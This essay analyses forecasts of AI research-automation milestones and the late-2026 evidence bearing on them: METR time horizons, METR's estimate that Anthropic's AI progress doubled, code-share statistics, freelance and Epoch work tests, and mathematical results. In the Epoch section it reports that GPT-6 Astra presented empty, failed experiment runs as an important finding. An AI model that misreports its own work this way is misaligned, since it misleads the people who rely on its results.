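*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The August update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, which would stretch a one-year gap to between 13 and 17 months. This is weak evidence about the gaps between milestones, because the grading covered measures such as benchmark scores and revenue at a time when people still did most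 of the research. The pace could change once AI takes over the research.

Forecast dates for different milestones have also tended to move together. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed.

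Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published the latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on November 10, 2026, in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-times speedup, which put this measure five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

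Extending the recent trend in research taste gave a date of July or September 2027, while extending employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The 2027 dates all depend on that estimate, so their closeness adds little confidence.

Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which implies a short gap. For example, a forecaster might give a 75% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, and a 50% chance that it arrives and TED-AI follows by the end of that year. This forecaster expects TED-AI to follow within 2027 in two-thirds of the cases where the superhuman AI researcher arrives that year.

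### Other estimates of the gaps

In 2026, Cotra guessed in Planned Obsolescence that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Cotra expects the last gap to be the shortest because a company at parity would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Kokotajlo and Lifland's first gap, from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, covers roughly the same distance, since the coder probably belongs narrowly at parity and the researcher at supremacy. They expected it to take about four months, within Cotra's limit of a year.

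OpenAI's targets for its research intern and automated AI researcher are 18 months apart. Going from the intern to the researcher takes OpenAI from below adequacy to adequacy or higher, so the gap is fairly close to Cotra's guess of a couple of years.

In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Clark estimated that AI could already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He forecast that AI would probably do AI research without people by the end of 2028, about two and a half years later. He thinks the field mostly advances by making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so fairly uncreative AI could keep making progress, though more slowly. If he is right, the gap between automated engineering and adequacy in AI research could be short even if AI's research taste improves slowly.

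Redwood Research's November 2025 post contains the timeline with the shortest gaps, which Greenblatt worked out for Anthropic's forecast. In it, AI automates research engineering in December 2026, AI research in February 2027 and, by March, everything else that powerful AI must do. Greenblatt produced it by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length, so it isn't independent evidence that the gaps are short.

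Greenblatt mainly doubted the early part of the timeline. He expected a large gap, possibly a few years, between AI mastering the coding benchmarks of 2025 and automating all the engineering at an AI company. He also thought AI would have to become much more capable before it could greatly speed up research. In early 2026, he revised his forecast toward faster progress in another post for Redwood Research, after finding that AI could handle easily checked software tasks about five times as long as he had expected.

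### Compute, data and the physical world

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who wrote an explainer of METR's findings, doubts that the later gaps will be so short. Tadepalli points out that the findings concern only AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might lack the data to become an expert in other fields, and faster AI research is not evidence that it could get that data. Tadepalli considers this bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that it exists.

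The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects TED-AI to follow quickly after a superhuman AI researcher, because the researcher could build better AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The better AI might also need far less data to learn new skills, as Cotra expects. This argument is convincing for work that AI can practice and check on a computer, but less so for jobs such as running a business, where it may take a year to find out whether a decision was right.

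Tadepalli also questions how much of the recent acceleration came from AI. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli used a model of Greenblatt's to calculate that if this computing power grew twice as fast as usual, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Some of the speedup that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI may come from this added computing power. In that case, the multiplier is lower than they think, and the gaps between milestones are likely to be longer.

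Kokotajlo and Lifland had responded to a more general version of this argument in April 2025. They agreed that computing power matters a great deal, but noted that AI companies pay their top researchers extremely well, which would be strange if talent made little difference. This is a reasonable point about human researchers, but it doesn't show that the benefits of talent keep growing when AI becomes far better than the best of them. The short gaps between the later milestones depend on that continued growth.

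Physical work could cause the longest delays, because a better chip or robot makes little difference until a company has manufactured it in large numbers. Clark gives drug trials as another example of a slow physical process. These delays matter more for milestones that include physical work, as the charter's AGI does on some readings, than for TED-AI.

### When the choice of milestone matters most

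Confusing two milestones can shift a forecast by a month or by several years.

| Milestones | Estimated gap | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research and powerful AI | 1 month | Greenblatt, for a forecast he doubted |
| Superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher | 4 to 7 months | Kokotajlo and Lifland; FutureSearch |
| Parity and supremacy in AI research | Up to 1 year | Cotra |
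| OpenAI's research intern and automated AI researcher | 18 months | OpenAI, as targets |
| Adequacy and parity in AI research | About 2 years | Cotra |
| Automated Coder and superintelligence | 60% chance of less than 3 years | Lifland |

Most of the years-long gaps between milestones begin while people are still doing much of the research. For example, someone who mistakes OpenAI's automated research intern for an automated researcher is off by at least a year and a half, even if OpenAI meets its own deadline.

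Confusing the higher milestones with one another matters less if automated research is as fast as the AI Futures Project expects. Tadepalli, for example, summarizes the group's November forecast as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, although the 35% to 65% chance was for TED-AI, which requires much less skill. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the two milestones might be a few months apart. If the doublings slow down, they could be years apart, so people who expect slow progress have the most reason to distinguish them.

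A milestone that includes physical work could come even later, by a decade or more if Lee is right about how long robots will take to replace manual workers. A forecast of AGI for 2028 that covers only remote work might therefore be compatible with a forecast for the late 2030s that also includes plumbers and surgeons.

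## Where the AI systems of late 2026 stand

No company will dismiss its researchers as a test, so indirect measurements are the only way to place current systems on the research scale. Each measurement is relevant to only some of the milestones.

### Time horizons

AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR's best-known measurement, the *time horizon*, is the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls to 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave AI systems the same tasks. The length is in human working time, so an AI system with a horizon of ten hours might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes.

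The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They used new, harder tasks because models could already do nearly all of the old ones. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

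METR's new 27-hour figure is most relevant to OpenAI's research intern milestone, since 27 hours is a little over three working days and some of the intern's tasks take a skilled researcher a few days. But the figure is for tasks with checkable answers. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention, so the time horizon for everyday research may be much shorter.

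*AI 2027*'s definition of a superhuman coder doesn't mention task length, so forecasters have to assume what horizon the coder needs. The horizon trend can't show which assumption is right. Suppose one forecaster assumes a working month (about 167 hours) and another assumes a working year (about 2,000 hours). If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month around September 2027 and a year around October 2028.

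The assumption has to account for everything the horizon doesn't measure. The horizon is set at a 50% success rate, but a company's top coder doesn't fail half the time, and METR compares AI with skilled people rather than with that coder. The definition also requires 30 times the speed and 30 times the number of agents on 5% of the company's compute, so a system with a one-year horizon could still be too slow or need too much compute. But if long projects divide neatly into short ones, a horizon of a few weeks might be enough. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes a broader inference, from software tasks to the replacement of a large share of all knowledge workers.

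METR also tested models on tasks that are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, which is close to research taste, so the evaluation-design result is evidence against AI having reached the milestones that require it to choose its own experiments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving at these harder-to-score tasks.

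### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

A time horizon measures what a model can do alone, but not how much it helps a company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The baseline for "about twice as fast" is Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

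| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the same kind of data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues used the same figure in their November forecast.

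Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR made a narrower claim that covered only well-specified tasks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This doesn't fully address Tadepalli's concern about computing power for experiments.

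Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The public figures alone would support anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling. METR's judgment still deserves some weight, because its staff saw the private evidence, took no payment and disclosed how much Anthropic had removed.

Anthropic's safety policy has a milestone that depends on these numbers, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put it just below two, and that METR calculated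 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. That is plausible if the threshold requires the total pace to double, but not if AI alone must double it, because AI's contribution is a factor of only 1.7.

### Why 45 times the code isn't 45 times the progress

Anthropic's figures on code are much larger. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. By the third quarter the multiple was over 45, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which describes the company's October securities filing.

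Code per engineer therefore grew more than fivefold between one quarter and the next. Nothing in METR's estimates suggests that research sped up nearly as much. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but going without them had presumably not slowed the company much.

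Even if every line of code were valuable, much of the gain from writing it faster would not carry over to the final model. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time, and they now write the same code 8 or 45 times as fast. Suppose also that better algorithms used to provide half of all progress, and that training compute keeps growing as before. In Cotra's simple model, algorithms improve with the square root of research labor when the computing power for experiments is fixed.

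| Speedup | 8 times the coding speed | 45 times the coding speed |
|---|---|---|
| All research labor | 1.78 times | 1.96 times |
| Better algorithms | 1.33 times | 1.40 times |
| Overall progress | 1.17 times | 1.20 times |

Going from 8 to 45 adds almost nothing, because coding has already stopped taking much time.

If METR's estimate is right, the same reasoning implies that AI must be doing much more than writing code. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much research labor. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so the labor needed today may be about ten times as much. Cotra compares this to every researcher getting ten days of work done each day. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup of about 12 times.

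Such reports are weak evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) criticized another Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

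Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead tries to measure who does the research. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The estimate also measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress. If people lead the most important quarter of the work, the company could depend on them for far more than a quarter of its results.

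### Could the research continue without people?

The best evidence for adequacy, the point at which AI alone can make some progress, is an experiment that Anthropic described in *When AI builds itself*. A weak AI model supervised the training of a stronger one, with the aim of bringing the stronger model as close as possible to the performance it would reach if trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

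If the staff left such agents a long list of problems whose solutions could be scored reliably, the agents could probably make some progress alone. This fits another Anthropic test, in which Claude Mythos Preview made the code that trains a small model run about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Such progress would count toward adequacy, which requires no minimum speed. But the agents might do badly once they finished the list and had to write a new one.

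Evidence about that ability is mixed. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the sample included only wrong turns, the result doesn't show that the model has better judgment overall. When Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to METR's estimate of the acceleration, AI reached a median researcher's level of research taste by September 2026 in the median simulation. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not design a single useful evaluation. Anthropic says that Claude still has large weaknesses in choosing goals.

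AI is probably well short of parity. Suppose Anthropic's staff could improve algorithms by 100 units a year without AI, and now improve them by 250 with it, which is in the middle of Cotra's range. Losing the AI would reduce progress by 150 units a year. Losing the staff would reduce it by less than that only if the AI could make more than 100 units of progress alone, which is more than the staff could make without AI. A system that needs people to choose most of its goals is unlikely to do this. Current systems are therefore probably close to adequacy, and may already have reached it.

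### Freelance projects and office work

The broader milestones depend on work outside AI companies. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects from 23 fields that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

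By this measure, AI still fails at most remote freelance projects, which is evidence that it doesn't meet the charter's definition of AGI, even if "work" excludes physical jobs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a project combines many tasks, and an agent might do nine of ten well but fail the project because of the last. The index also counts projects equally, while the charter's phrase "economically valuable" suggests that expensive ones should count for more. Matching a professional is roughly the standard for Google DeepMind's Competent level, and 41.3% of projects isn't "most" on any reading.

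Epoch AI applied a stricter standard to its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded AI on tasks such as graphic design and planning research by the standards they would apply to an employee. In October, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In the November test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 reached 82%. None of the six models met the full standard on any task.

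A model can have a high average score without producing any acceptable work. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only about once in seven attempts. Models can also make mistakes serious enough that a human researcher who made them would need close supervision. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models.

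The result here also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Two Claude models met the standard of a contractor, but not of an employee, at analyzing a data center. Epoch AI's employees are probably better at its work than the median skilled adult, so failing its test doesn't rule out Competent AGI. Hong and colleagues had also removed the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt.

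### Famous theorems and powerful AI

AI has done far better in mathematics. In November 2026, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In December, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether certain transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces must map some smaller subspace into itself. Claude constructed a transformation that doesn't, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

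Amodei gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of the intelligence he meant by powerful AI. A mathematician with these results would be among the best in the world, so it is reasonable to say that AI now meets the Nobel-level standard in mathematics. AI may reach that standard next in physics, since Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

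But Amodei's standard covers most relevant fields, including biology and writing. Mathematics is unusually favorable to AI because a computer can check a proof, but it can't check in the same way whether a biology experiment is good. AI ability varies even between closely related fields. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

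Of the other properties of powerful AI, speed and the number of copies are probably not the main obstacles. Working alone for hours or days is partly within reach, but METR's results don't extend to tasks of several weeks. AI systems are still far from exceeding the most capable people at everything they can do remotely, since the best agent fails at more than half of freelance projects.

### A verdict for each milestone

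| Milestone | Verdict | Reading on which it depends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Met | The definition sets no success rate and allows human help |
| Automated Coder (December 2025) | Undecidable | Whether AI could match the old coding staff with no engineers to direct it |
| Competent AGI | Not met | A bare majority of short, separate tasks might be enough on the loosest reading |
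| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Not met | "Larger" projects must be larger than the experiments AI has completed so far |
| The charter's AGI | Undecidable | Arguably met for separate remote tasks; not met for whole jobs or if physical work counts fully |
| Superintelligence in the 2026 bill | Undecidable | Arguably met against typical people; not met against the best |
| Superhuman coder (April 2025) | Not met | None; no published evidence shows the required speed and number at a top coder's level |
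| Exceptional AGI | Not met | AI reaches the 99th percentile in some fields, but not in most |
| Powerful AI | Partly met | Nobel-level in mathematics, but not in most fields or at all remote work |
| Superhuman AI researcher (both versions) | Not met | None; both require the best researchers' taste |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Not met | None; even the precise version requires 95% of remote jobs |
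| Aguirre's full AGI | Not met | None; it requires top-expert ability at roughly all intellectual tasks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, Superhuman general AI, *AI 2027*'s superintelligence, the *Statement*'s superintelligence | Not met | None |

The Automated Coder, which amounts to parity in coding alone, is the hardest milestone to judge as met or unmet. Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, and by mid-2026 many of the company's staff thought the code was about as good as a person's. In May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, though another copy of Claude judged the results. But engineers still direct and review the work, and nobody has published what happens when they don't. A company could find out by having one team work for a month with AI and no engineers, while a similar team works with engineers and no AI.
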